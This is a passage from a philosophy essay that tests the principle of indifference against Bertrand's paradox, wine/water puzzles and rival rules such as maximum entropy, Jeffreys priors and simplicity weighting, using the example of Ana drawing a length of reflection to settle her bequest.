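| wine divided by water | 1/9 to 9 | 1 or less | 1/10 |
| water divided by wine | 1/9 to 9 | 1 or more | 9/10 |

In the second row, the favourable part of the range has length 1 − 1/9 = 8/9, and the whole range has length 9 − 1/9 = 80/9, so the probability is 1/10. The third row reverses the ratio, which changes the probability to 9/10 even though the question is the same.

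With the cubes, we could look for more information. If the machine had a dial marked in centimetres and the operator turned it without looking, we would have a reason to spread the probability evenly over edge lengths. Van Fraassen accepts that such facts would help, but the principle of indifference is supposed to provide an answer without them. He thinks these examples are especially damaging because the principle appeals to symmetry. Symmetry requires problems that are essentially the same to have the same answer, but here rewording the problem changes the answer.

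### How long Ana reflects

Suppose Ana gives every year of reflection the same probability. The range from 1 to 100 is 99 years long, and F covers the first 9, so F's probability is 9/99, or about 9%.

But the years may not be equally important. Going from 1 year to 2 doubles the time she has to think, while going from 99 to 100 adds only about 1%. She might prefer to give the range from 1 to 10 years the same probability as the range from 10 to 100, since the time grows tenfold in each. This spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the time. The base-10 logarithms of 1, 10 and 100 are 0, 1 and 2, so F covers half of this range and has a probability of 50%.

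She could also describe her reflection by its pace. If she has a fixed programme of reading and visits, her pace is the fraction she completes each year, or 1 divided by the number of years she takes. It ranges from 0.01 (100 years) to 1 (1 year), and F covers everything above 0.1. If every pace is equally likely, F has a probability of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.01), or about 91%.

The quantity used to describe a condition like this is its *parametrization*. Time, its logarithm and pace all describe the same lengths of reflection, but spreading probability evenly over each (making it uniform) leads to very different draws. Half of all draws are longer than 50.5 years if time is uniform, 10 years if the logarithm is uniform, and about 2 years if pace is uniform. Averaging the verdicts would give the family about $27,000 of Ana's $300,000 estate with uniform time, $150,000 with a uniform logarithm and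 $273,000 with uniform pace.

We can get all these answers from one formula. Let *T* be the time in years, and suppose that its *k*-th power, *T*^*k*, is uniform. When *k* is 1 this is the time itself, and when *k* is −1 it is the pace. The whole range extends from 1 to 100^*k*, and F covers the part from 1 to 10^*k*, so

P(F) = (10^*k* − 1)/(100^*k* − 1).

Since 100^*k* is the square of 10^*k*, the denominator equals (10^*k* − 1)(10^*k* + 1). The first factor cancels, leaving

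P(F) = 1/(1 + 10^*k*).

When *k* is exactly 0, *T*^*k* is always 1, so there is no range to spread the probability over. But as *k* approaches 0, the distribution approaches a uniform distribution over the logarithm of *T*, and the formula correctly gives 1/2.

| Power *k* | What is uniform | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | square of the time | 1% |
| 1 | time | 9% |
| 1/2 | square root of the time | 24% |
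| 0 | logarithm of the time | 50% |
| −1/2 | square root of the pace | 76% |
| −1 | pace | 91% |
| −2 | square of the pace | 99% |

In this family, setting *k* to the base-10 logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p* gives F a probability of *p*, for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. If Ana's daughter wants F to have an 80% chance, she can propose a *k* of about −0.6, and a charity that wants S to have an 80% chance can propose 0.6. Nobody would find these powers natural, but time, its logarithm and pace are all reasonable descriptions, and they already give F probabilities ranging from 9% to 91%.

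The logarithm has one advantage over the other choices. The logarithm of any power of *T* is a constant multiple of the logarithm of *T*, so squaring the time or replacing it with the pace leaves the probability of F at 50%. But other redescriptions can change it. Ana is eighty, so *t* more years of reflection would make up a share *t*/(80 + *t*) of her life. The share ranges from 1/81 to 5/9 and is 1/9 when *t* is ten years. If the share is uniform, F has a probability of 2/11, or 18%. If the logarithm of the share is uniform, F has a probability of 58%.

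### Where the range stops

The probability also depends on the limits. If we raise the ceiling to 1,000 years, the logarithm goes from 0 to 3 and F still covers only the part from 0 to 1, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If we instead lower the floor to a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, and assume that Ana would still end at F after such a short time, its probability rises to 2/3.

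| Range of reflection | Time uniform | Logarithm uniform | Pace uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 years | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 to 1,000 years | 0.9% | 33% | 90% |
| 0.1 to 100 years | 10% | 67% | 99% |

A distribution that is uniform over time depends heavily on the upper limit on time, because most of the range is near that limit. The lower limit matters more if the distribution is uniform over pace, and both limits matter if it is uniform over the logarithm of time.

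Since these years are imaginary, Ana's lifespan doesn't limit them. She has to decide which lengths are eligible, just as she had to decide which advisors were. Five weeks of reflection may be too short to count as idealization, and after a thousand years she may care about things that the present Ana would find unrecognizable. These are reasons to set limits, but they don't determine exact numbers.

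If longer reflection is always better, Ana should follow the verdict she would reach at the end instead of drawing a length. In this example that would favour S, because her verdict never changes after the tenth year. But someone who worries about Ana drifting away from herself will deny that longer is always better. And if her verdict kept changing, the answer would again depend on where the range stops.

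### Why a continuum needs a measure

Shackel explains what goes wrong in these cases using *measure theory*, the part of mathematics that deals with the sizes of sets. With a die, we can give each face the same probability and add up the probabilities of the faces. But Ana can't find the probability of F by adding up the probabilities of exact lengths of reflection, because each one, such as exactly ten years, has a probability of zero. She has to give probabilities to ranges of lengths instead.

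To do that, she needs to know which sets of lengths have a size. Mathematicians collect these into a family called a *σ-algebra*. It contains the whole range. If it contains a set, it also contains everything in the range outside that set, and if it contains every set on an infinite list, it contains the set that combines them all. She also needs a measure μ that gives each set in the family a size. Only then can she apply the principle of indifference, by giving equal probabilities to sets of equal size. The probability of a set *A* is its share of the whole range *X*:

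P(*A*) = μ(*A*)/μ(*X*).

Ana could measure the size of the set of lengths between *a* and *b* as *b* − *a*, log *b* − log *a*, or 1/*a* − 1/*b*. These measures give F its probabilities of 9%, 50% and 91%, respectively. With any of them, she follows the principle by giving equal probabilities to sets of equal size, so she needs some other reason to choose among them.

Chords are an especially hard case because, according to Shackel, no measure on them is natural. People borrow a measure from a line or disc by matching each chord with a point on it. But matching doesn't preserve size. We can pair each point on a 1 cm line with a different point on a 2 cm line and have none left over, although the second line is twice as long. There are infinitely many ways to match the chords, and Shackel thinks that for any probability, some matching would probably produce it.

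Ana uses the length of reflection to vary how far she is idealized, but it would take a further argument to show that equal amounts of time are equal amounts of idealization. The fact that we already measure time in years doesn't show this, just as the fact that we already measure edges in centimetres and volumes in cubic centimetres doesn't tell us which to use for the cubes.

Shackel acknowledges that the chords could have a natural measure we don't know about. The principle of indifference would then determine an answer, but we couldn't work it out. That wouldn't help Ana, who has to hold an actual draw.

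Opinions differ about how much this damages the principle. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox as a proof that probabilities can change when we relabel the possibilities. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* treats the principle's validity as undecided. A mathematical version would need constraints linking all the probability distributions that describe the same events, and nobody has proved whether suitable constraints exist. Even on this more hopeful view, Ana has no constraints to use yet.

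### An endless list of options

Ana might try to avoid the continuum by counting rounds of reflection. In each round she reviews her previous conclusions, and she can always add another, so her options are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose nine or fewer rounds lead her to F and ten or more lead her to S. She no longer needs a ceiling or a choice between years and logarithms, but she still has to work out whether she can give every option the same chance.

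If each number of rounds has a probability of one in a million, the first two million numbers have a total probability of 2. Any other positive probability, however small, also gives a total above 1 once enough numbers are included. If each number has a probability of zero, the total is zero instead of 1.

This last step uses *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of non-overlapping options is the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti observed that a fair lottery over the natural numbers can't satisfy all the standard axioms of probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* explains. Lengths between 1 and 100 years don't cause this problem because there are too many to put on even an infinite list. Each exact length can have a probability of zero while the whole range has a probability of 1.

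If Ana keeps countable additivity, she has to favour some numbers of rounds over others. She could toss a coin after each round and stop when it lands heads. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. F gets 511/512, or about 99.8%. If she instead gives herself a 1% chance of stopping after each round, F gets about 8.6%. Whatever distribution she uses, some finite number of options at the start of the list will together have at least 99% of the probability.

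De Finetti preferred to replace countable additivity with *finite additivity*, which lets us add up the probabilities of only finitely many options. Each number of rounds can then have a probability of zero although the whole list has a probability of 1. But every finite set of options also has a probability of zero, as the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* notes. F therefore has a probability of zero, and it still would if Ana favoured her family for the first billion rounds.

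Suppose instead that she ends at F after any odd number of rounds and at S after any even number. Giving every number of rounds the same chance doesn't require giving each verdict a probability of 1/2. Each number's chance is zero, which is compatible with any probability for the odd numbers as a group.

She could ask for more fairness by requiring that renumbering the options never changes the probabilities, but this leads to a contradiction. We can divide the numbers into three infinite groups: 1, 4, 7 and so on; 2, 5, 8 and so on; and 3, 6, 9 and so on. We can renumber the options so that any two groups trade places, so each group must have a probability of 1/3. But we can also renumber them so that the first group trades places with the other two combined, since both contain infinitely many numbers. The first group must then have the same probability as the other two combined, which is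 2/3.

Giving up countable additivity causes other problems. Suppose Ana draws two numbers independently in de Finetti's way and seals them in separate envelopes. She knows before opening either that, whichever she opens first, she should then be certain that the other holds a larger number, because only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to any number she could find.

She would also accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together are guaranteed to lose her money. For each number, she could promise to pay a stranger $1 if that number comes up. Since each number has a probability of zero, she should be willing to make each promise for free. But some number must come up, so she is certain to lose $1.

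In *Beyond finite additivity*, Howson (2024) describes a strongly paradoxical result that Lester Dubins derived from giving up countable additivity, but adds that a much weaker rule blocks it. In *Countable Additivity and the De Finetti Lottery*, Bartha (2004) tries to reconcile de Finetti's lottery with the betting argument by slightly generalizing the betting framework. He would allow exceptions for such lotteries but keep countable additivity elsewhere.

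Shackel mentions giving up countable additivity as a way to avoid Bertrand's paradox, but warns that this may leave an impoverished theory of probability. Giving it up seems of little use to Ana when she measures her reflection in years, because she is then dividing the probability between just two sets, F and S, and her three parametrizations disagree even if she never adds infinitely many probabilities.

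### One question or several?

In his 2007 article, Shackel argued that there are only two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to distinguish several questions that Bertrand treated as one, each with its own answer. The other is to show that he asked a single question with one correct answer. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried the second approach. He argued that the answer is 1/2 because it shouldn't depend on the circle's size or position.

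The philosopher Louis Marinoff defended the first approach in 1994. He thought Bertrand hadn't specified how to generate the random chord. Marinoff first separated procedures that start on the circle, outside it and inside it, then distinguished seven questions in all, though he allowed that there might be infinitely many. Each question has a consistent answer, so there is no contradiction.

Van Fraassen had already objected to this kind of response, for the same reason as with the cubes. If someone has to tell us which quantity to spread the probability over, the principle of indifference doesn't determine the probabilities by itself.

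Shackel also denies that Bertrand's question is ambiguous. He thinks there is such a thing as random choice in general, and that Bertrand was asking about it. He compares this to asking how to get to the riverbank, which is one question even if there are several routes. By contrast, there is no such thing as Fred in general, so if someone asks how much Fred weighs, we can reasonably ask which Fred they mean.

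This comparison isn't very convincing, because all the routes lead to the same riverbank, while Bertrand's three methods lead to different probabilities. A closer parallel would be asking how long it takes to get to the riverbank, and a sensible reply would be that it depends on the route.

Shackel also argues, without relying on the comparison, that the principle of indifference is supposed to handle ignorance, including ignorance of how someone chose the chord. He thinks that applying the principle to the methods of choosing, which he calls meta-indifference, leads back to the same paradox. He concedes that the dispute becomes finely balanced once a defender denies that there is any general probability to find. In a 2024 book, he proposes a solution that restricts the cases to which the principle applies.

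Distinguishing questions makes sense when there is an actual process to ask about. If birds fly over a circular flower bed, their paths across it are chords, and we can count how many are longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The proportion might be different for gas particles crossing a round container, and the two results would not contradict each other.

Ana can also distinguish a separate question for each parametrization, but no bird or particle already determines how long she reflects, so she has to build the randomizing device herself. She could make a spinner with the years from 1 to 100 evenly spaced around its edge, or space them like the numbers on a slide rule, with the gap from 1 to 10 as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. Both spinners could be perfectly balanced, so she couldn't choose between them by testing for fairness.

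The questions she distinguishes also rest on different ideas about what reflection does. She has some reason to count years if each additional year of thinking improves her judgment by the same amount, but the logarithm looks better if each doubling of the time does. Psychologists might be able to tell her how quickly people's views change as they reflect, which would give her a reason to prefer one measure if she thinks that change is what should count.

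For example, suppose Ana would revise her outlook 20 times over the hundred years, 12 of them in the first ten years. If she treats each revision as an equal step, F gets 12/20, or 60%. Revisions are more closely connected to idealization than calendar years are, but to count them she has to be able to say when one ends and the next begins. If she gradually became more sympathetic to strangers over several years, that could count as one revision or as ten.

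## Rules meant to single out one neutral distribution

Ana could instead look for a rule that leads to the same distribution however she describes her options. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several, partly because they thought equal chances were too useful to abandon. Shackel even holds that the principle of indifference must be true. He argues that it makes no sense for someone to give the king of hearts and the ace of spades different probabilities if she has no more reason to expect one than the other. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, pointed to the principle's successes, such as James Clerk Maxwell's correct prediction of the viscosity of gases in the nineteenth century. Maxwell treated certain cases as equally possible, without any data on how often they occurred.

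### Symmetry

Jaynes thought it was a mistake to apply indifference to events, and proposed applying it to whole problems instead. If a problem doesn't specify some circumstance, a definite answer can't depend on it. A question about poker hands doesn't mention the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the answer must stay the same under all 52! rearrangements of the deck. A set of changes like this is called a *transformation group*. Jaynes hoped that in many problems only one distribution would stay the same under every change in the group.

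He tried this on Bertrand's random chord, which has a probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 of being longer than the triangle's side, depending on how the chord is chosen. He imagined tossing a long straw onto a circle on the floor to make the chord. The question doesn't specify which way an observer faces, how big the circle is or where it lies. The observer's direction doesn't matter for the chord's length, but the circle's size and position do.

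Let *G*(*a*) be the chance that the chord's midpoint lies within a fraction *a* of the radius from the centre. The answer to Bertrand's question is *G*(1/2). If size makes no difference, the straws that cross a smaller circle with the same centre must form the same pattern across it as all the straws form across the larger one. Then *G*(*ab*) = *G*(*a*) × *G*(*b*), which holds for a continuous *G* only if *G*(*a*) = *a*^*q* for some positive number *q*. The answer is therefore (1/2)^*q*, which is 1/2 if *q* is 1 and 1/4 if *q* is 2. The equation rules out the method that gives 1/3, because under that method *G*(1/2) × *G*(1/2) is about 11% while *G*(1/4) is about 16%.

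Requiring that the chances not depend on the circle's position determines *q*. Sliding the circle sideways under a set of parallel straws shifts the distance from the centre to each straw by the same amount. The chances stay the same only if equal ranges of distance are equally likely, so *q* is 1 and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords closely matched his prediction.

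However, Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries. Suppose someone throws darts instead, each with a straw pinned to it, and turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If we slide the circle sideways, the dart stays where it landed, so the chances are unchanged only if equal areas have equal chances. Then *q* is 2 and the answer is 1/4. To get 1/3, Drory stood a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of the resulting chords (34%) were longer than the triangle's side.

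Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. In Jaynes's argument, one straw picks out chords in several circles, and the chances have to match from circle to circle. That requirement makes sense for straws on a floor, but Bertrand asked about a chord of a circle, and nothing in his question connects it to chords of other circles.

The best defence of Jaynes is that his answer doesn't require anyone to control the straws. Tosses that produced any other distribution would give different distributions on circles a few inches apart, and hardly anyone is that skilful, so we can predict what straws will do. But Drory's falling stick gave a different answer, and he had no special control over it either. Caputo and Buonocore (2025), in *On Bertrand’s Paradox and a Bridge Between the Principle of Indifference*, conclude, much as Marinoff did, that all the proposed answers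 are valid once someone specifies the random device. The symmetries then help to calculate what the device will do, which is how Drory recommends using them. Ana needs help earlier, in deciding which device to build.

The shuffling argument from the poker example gives all six orders of the letters, the arguments and the visit the same probability only if the three considerations are interchangeable. Ana's aren't, because only the letters lead to her family (F) when they come first. Nuclear TALENT's physics lecture notes, *Indifferences and translation groups*, attach the same condition to a die. Each face gets 1/6 provided that nothing we know breaks the symmetry between the faces. Ana may still decide that the differences between her considerations are irrelevant to how well each order idealizes her, but Keynes said people make that kind of judgment before they apply the principle.

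Relabelling does slightly better with her five advisors. If the three pupils are interchangeable, they must all have the same probability *w*, and if the two independent advisors are interchangeable, they must have the same probability *v*. But this only requires that 3*w* + 2*v* = 1, so F's probability, 3*w*, could be 3/5, 1/3 or any other value from 0 to 1.

### Changing the units

A symmetry argument also seems to favour one distribution over lengths of reflection. Suppose Ana measures time in years and her lawyer measures it in months. If the choice of unit is arbitrary, perhaps they should use the same density function *p*, which gives the probability per unit of time. They should also assign the same probability to any actual stretch of time. For a unit that is 1/*c* of a year, these requirements give *c* × *p*(*ct*) = *p*(*t*). Setting *t* to 1 gives *p*(*c*) = *p*(1)/*c*, so the density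 is inversely proportional to the length of reflection. This distribution is uniform over the logarithm of time and gives F 50%.

Over all positive lengths, though, it isn't a probability distribution. It gives the same size to every tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 years or 10 to 100, and there are infinitely many of these, so the total is infinite. Ana has to fix limits before she can use it, and we saw that raising the ceiling from 100 years to 1,000 lowers F to 1/3.

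Once Ana has fixed the limits, a change of unit no longer rules out the alternatives. If all lengths from 1 to 100 years are equally likely, so are all lengths from 12 to 1,200 months, and F gets 9% either way. The argument rules out this distribution only because its formula changes, from 1/99 per year to 1/1,188 per month, whereas the logarithmic density is about 0.217/*t* in both units. It is hard to see why she should care about the formula when the probabilities stay the same.

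Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, objects to Jaynes's defense of the argument, which was that two people who use different units, and are otherwise ignorant, have the same knowledge. Norton points out that they also know how their units are related. If one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the second person's number will be 60 times as large, so their situations aren't quite alike.

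Norton would apply symmetry only to descriptions that differ just in notation, where the same rule converts each into the other. We can come close to this in Ana's case by measuring her pace as the percentage of her programme she completes each year. Her time and her pace then both run from 1 to 100, and each number is 100 divided by the other, so 20 years means 5% a year. If neither description should take priority, the chance that her time is below 10 years should equal the chance that her pace is below 10% a year. A pace below 10% a year means a time above 10 years, so F gets 1/2.

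But she can also count from the other end of the range by replacing *t* with 101 − *t*. This turns 2 into 99 and 99 into 2, so it too converts in both directions. The new symmetry requires the chance of less than 10 years to equal the chance of more than 91, while the previous one requires it to equal the chance of more than 10. Both can be true only if there is no chance of anything between 10 and 91 years. Repeating the argument with other numbers in place of 10 rules out every length between 1 and 100, leaving equal chances of exactly 1 year and exactly 100.

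Norton proves more generally that, with enough competing symmetries, no probability distribution over an open range satisfies them all. Jaynes had conceded a similar point about the wine and water puzzle, which he suspected leaves too much unspecified for any solution to respect every symmetry. A defender could object that nobody measures reflection backwards from 101. That seems fair, but it relies on a judgment about which descriptions are natural, and Ana was hoping that symmetry would make such judgments unnecessary.

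Norton's own solution is to keep the symmetries and give up probabilities. He thinks someone in complete ignorance should have the same degree of belief in every proposition that could be true or false. With three possible advisors, she would believe "it is the economist" exactly as much as "it is the economist or the philosopher". A probability distribution allows this only if the philosopher has a probability of zero. The same reasoning would give every advisor a probability of zero, so no distribution works. This may be a good account of ignorance, but it doesn't give Ana the probabilities she needs to run a lottery.

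### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed the *maximum entropy principle*, under which a person chooses the most uncertain distribution consistent with what she knows. The measure of uncertainty is from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. If the options have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ).

For Ana's three advisors, probabilities of 1/3 each have an entropy of about 1.58 bits. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and certainty about one advisor has 0. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, explain that the rule is appealing because, if bias is a kind of unwarranted certainty, the most uncertain distribution should be the least biased.

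Given a finite list of options and no other information, entropy is greatest when the options are equally probable. The maximum-entropy rule therefore gives F a probability of 1/3 if Ana lists three advisors, and 1/2 if she instead lists two groups, relatives and outsiders.

The maximum-entropy rule is more useful when Ana has information that equal probabilities would ignore. Nobody can give the same positive chance to every number of rounds in an endless list. But if Ana has a reason to make the average number of rounds equal to *m*, the distribution with the greatest entropy is the one where she stops after each round with a chance of 1/*m*. An average of 2 gives the earlier coin toss, and an average of 10 gives F 61%. The rule doesn't determine the average, so Ana has to supply it.

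For the length of her reflection, the obvious extension of Shannon's formula replaces the sum with an integral, −∫ *p*(*t*) ln *p*(*t*) d*t*. This quantity depends on how she measures the length, and so does the distribution that comes out on top:

| Distribution over 1 to 100 years | Entropy measured over years | Entropy measured over log₁₀ of years |
|---|---|---|
| uniform over time | 4.60 | 0.11 |
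| uniform over the logarithm | 3.83 | 0.69 |

The standard repair compares *p* with a *base measure* *m*, using −∫ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) d*t*. If Ana switches from years to their logarithm, *p* and *m* change by the same factor, so the result stays the same. But we can show that this version returns the base measure when there are no further constraints. Scale *m* so that it adds up to 1. Since ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1,

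∫ *p* ln(*m*/*p*) d*t* ≤ ∫ (*m* − *p*) d*t* = 1 − 1 = 0.

The entropy is therefore never above zero, and it is zero only when *p* equals *m*. Ana gets 9% for F if she starts with years and 50% if she starts with the logarithm. Jaynes recognized in 1968 that the rule needs a base measure on a continuum. He looked to transformation groups for one, which would bring Ana back to the problem of competing symmetries.

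Constraints can reduce the disagreement without removing it. Suppose Ana has a reason to make the average length of reflection about 21.5 years, which is already the average when the logarithm is uniform. With the logarithm as the base, F still gets 50%. With years as the base, the density now falls exponentially with length, and F rises from 9% to about 35%. More constraints could bring the two results closer, but each would need its own justification.

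Shackel and Rowbottom test the maximum entropy rule on the chord problem. They note that Jaynes's 1973 paper mentions maximum entropy in its abstract but never calculates an entropy. Since the set of chords has no measure of its own, they consider comparing all the distributions we could impose on it and picking the one with the most entropy. This works only if each distribution has a single entropy, at least one reaches the maximum, and any that tie give the same chance of a longer chord. They argue that the rule does not give a unique answer even under favourable assumptions, and that it creates a new paradox about chords.

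Chechile is more optimistic, claiming in *Bertrand’s Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem* to resolve the paradox by first clarifying the "primary variate", the quantity to which maximum entropy applies. If that quantity is the length of the chord, all lengths up to the diameter are equally likely. The triangle's side is about 87% of the diameter, so the probability that the chord is longer than the side is about 13%. This differs from all three of Bertrand's answers, and it depends on the choice of quantity.

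Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, add information from Benford's law. In many real collections of numbers, about 30% start with the digit 1. If the logarithm of Ana's time is uniform between 1 and 100 years, there is a 30% chance that the time starts with 1, compared with 11% if time itself is uniform. A collection of actual reflection times that obeyed Benford's law would therefore give her some evidence for making the logarithm uniform. But she has no such collection, and it would show how long people reflect rather than how long they should.

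### Jeffreys and reference priors

The statistician Harold Jeffreys dealt with parametrization more directly. In 1946 he proposed a rule that leads to the same probabilities however we describe the unknown quantity. The rule starts from a *statistical model*, which gives the probability *p*(*x* | θ) of each possible result *x* for each value of the unknown quantity θ. The *Fisher information* measures how sharply the probabilities of the results change with θ:

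*I*(θ) = E[(d ln *p*(*x* | θ)/dθ)²],

where E is the average over results. The *Jeffreys prior* is a distribution whose density is proportional to √*I*(θ). If we describe θ by another quantity φ, then √*I*(φ) equals √*I*(θ) multiplied by |dθ/dφ|. Probability densities change by exactly this factor when we change the description, so the prior gives the same answer in years, logarithms or pace.

Ana doesn't have a statistical model, however. Her verdict is certain to be F below ten years and S from ten years on. A small change in the length doesn't change these probabilities except at ten years, where they jump. The Fisher information is therefore undefined at ten years and zero everywhere else, so it can't be turned into a distribution.

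She could invent a model, but different models lead to different results, even with the same range of lengths and the same verdicts. Suppose she could observe only how many times she changed her mind, and this count followed a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with an average proportional to the length *T*. The Fisher information is then proportional to 1/*T*, so the square root of *T* is uniform and F gets 24%. Suppose instead she could observe only the wait until some event, and this wait followed an exponential distribution (a standard model for random waits) with an average of *T*. The Fisher information is then 1/*T*², so the logarithm of *T* is uniform and F gets 50%.

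She could also model the verdict as slightly unpredictable. Suppose the chance of F after *t* years is 1/(1 + *e*^((*t* − 10)/2)), which falls from about 99% at one year to 50% at ten and almost nothing at a hundred. Lengths below ten years then get about 46% of the probability. Lengths between 5 and 15 years, a tenth of the range, get about 69%, because the verdict gives the most information about the length where its chances are changing fastest. If Ana's view changed around ninety years instead of ten, F would still get about half. This distribution suits someone who wants to learn the length from the verdict, but Ana wants to know which lengths idealize her well, and a length doesn't idealize her better just because her verdict is changing there.

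*Reference priors*, which José Bernardo introduced in 1979, serve a similar purpose. They maximize how much a person expects to learn about the unknown quantity from repeated observations. In well-behaved problems with one continuous unknown, they match the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, they can depend on which one the statistician considers most important.

We can apply the same idea to Ana's advisors, with the verdict as the only data. She can expect to learn most from the verdict when F and S are equally likely, so her sister gets probability 1/2 and the other two share the remaining 1/2 in any proportion. Ana then counts recommendations instead of advisors, as she would under Gustafsson and Torpman's test for when two theories are the same.

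Statisticians have a good reason to use these priors, because they usually expect to collect data and want the data to affect the conclusion more than the starting point does. Ana won't collect any data between choosing her distribution and holding the draw, so her starting point has its full effect. Norton welcomes names such as "reference prior" for these distributions, because he thinks none of them should be called an "ignorance prior".

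### Simplicity

Scientists often favour simpler hypotheses, and Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula in the 1960s. Write each hypothesis as a computer program, find the shortest program that produces it, and let *L* be its length in bits. The hypothesis gets a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. This also handles an endless list, because the weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. (Nobody can calculate the shortest length in every case, so people who use the formula rely on approximations.)

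The result depends on the programming language. Suppose one language takes 5 bits to describe Ana's sister and 8 to describe each of the other advisors. A 3-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of 2³, or 8, so the weights are in the ratio 8:1:1 and F gets 80%. Another language might take 8 bits for the sister and 5 for each of the others. The ratio is then 1:8:8, and F gets 1/17, or about 6%.

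The same thing happens with rounds of reflection. If we write the number *n* as a string of *n* digits, it gets a weight of 2^(−*n*), as in the coin toss. Nine or fewer rounds then get 99.8% of the weight. A more compact code called Elias gamma uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits each for 2 and 3, 5 for 4 to 7, and 7 for 8 to 15. With this code, nine or fewer rounds get 1/2 + 2/8 + 4/32 + 2/128, or about 89%.

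Defenders of simplicity reply that the choice of language has a limited effect. Any general-purpose language can translate any other with a program of fixed length, so the length of a description can differ between two languages by at most a fixed number of bits. Enough evidence will outweigh this difference. But the fixed number could easily be hundreds of bits, while 3 bits were enough to change F from 33% to 80%, and Ana has no stream of evidence to outweigh it. Even if everyone agreed on a language, she would still need a reason to think that an advisor who is easy to describe is a better guide to her values. Horne raised the same doubt about using elegance to choose between ideal selves.

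Simplicity has also failed at the related task of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treats a person's behaviour as the product of her preferences and a *planner*, the process that turns preferences into actions. If we don't know how rational she is, many pairs of preferences and planners explain the same behaviour. Suppose Ana visits her family every Sunday. She may love them and plan well, or care mostly about strangers and give in to guilt, or have no preferences and act out of habit.

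Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, so the simplest explanation may not be the correct one. For example, we can say that a person is perfectly rational and that her only desire is to do exactly what she does. We can also reverse all her preferences and suppose that she always plans as badly as possible. They argued that a realistic explanation is likely to be more complex, because it has to specify which of her actions were mistakes, and her behaviour alone doesn't contain that information.

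Researchers responded by looking for additional assumptions. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour, but had to assume either that the person was close to rational or that her goals in some tasks were already known. The same year, Armstrong proposed starting from people's own partial models of what they want. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed how wrong a model of someone's behaviour can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about her preferences. These approaches may work well, but they rely on knowledge of people, or on judgments about what counts as a mistake, rather than on simplicity alone.

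### Accuracy

In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* (2016), Richard Pettigrew defends equal probabilities by arguing that someone without evidence should make her greatest possible inaccuracy as low as she can. One standard measure of inaccuracy, the *Brier score*, is the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth, where the true option counts as 1 and the others as 0.

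Suppose Ana has three advisors, including her sister, and believes that exactly one of them is the right guide. If she gives each a probability of 1/3, her score, where lower is better, is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 2/3, whoever the right guide is. If she gives her sister 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, her score falls to 3/8 if her sister is the right guide but rises to 7/8 if not. Whenever the probabilities are unequal, at least one advisor has less than 1/3, and the score is above 2/3 if that advisor is the right guide. Equal probabilities therefore give the lowest worst-case score.

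If there is no right guide, Ana's beliefs have nothing to be accurate about, but she could reinterpret the arithmetic as a measure of unfairness. Each advisor then has a complaint that grows the further the lottery is from one that advisor is certain to win. Equal chances minimize the largest complaint. This seems a reasonable way to treat equal claimants, but it is an argument about fairness, and Ana would first have to decide that the advisors are the ones with claims.

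Both versions also focus on the worst case, which Harsanyi thought irrational as a general policy. Pettigrew defends this focus by arguing that caution makes sense before a person has any evidence. However, in his 2022 book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* he allows for different attitudes to the risk of being inaccurate, so less cautious people can rationally start from unequal probabilities.

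The argument also assumes a given list of options. If Ana's two options are relatives and outsiders, she minimizes her worst-case inaccuracy by giving each a probability of 1/2. For lengths of reflection, she would need a way to score inaccuracy over a continuum, which again requires choosing a measure.

### Restricting indifference

If the trouble comes from applying the principle of indifference to too many partitions, we could try applying it only to the right ones. Some philosophers favour *natural* partitions, which group things by real similarities. This would rule out a contrived partition such as "Ana's sister" and "everyone else, plus the moon".

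Norton finds it far-fetched that some property of one description would entitle us to be indifferent over that description alone. Even if there is such a property, he adds, we may be too ignorant to know about it. In his version of the wine and water puzzle, no such property seems possible. The ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. If we spread probability evenly over the first ratio, the chance that the glass contains more water than wine is 2/3, but if we spread it evenly over the second, the chance is 1/3. The two descriptions differ only in that wine and water are swapped, so anything that makes one natural makes the other natural too.

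Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) suggests spreading probability evenly over whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. On a road of fixed length, a car's speed explains its travel time, and not the other way around, so on this view we should spread probability evenly over speed. The reason for choosing this parametrization comes from how the world works rather than from how we happen to describe it.

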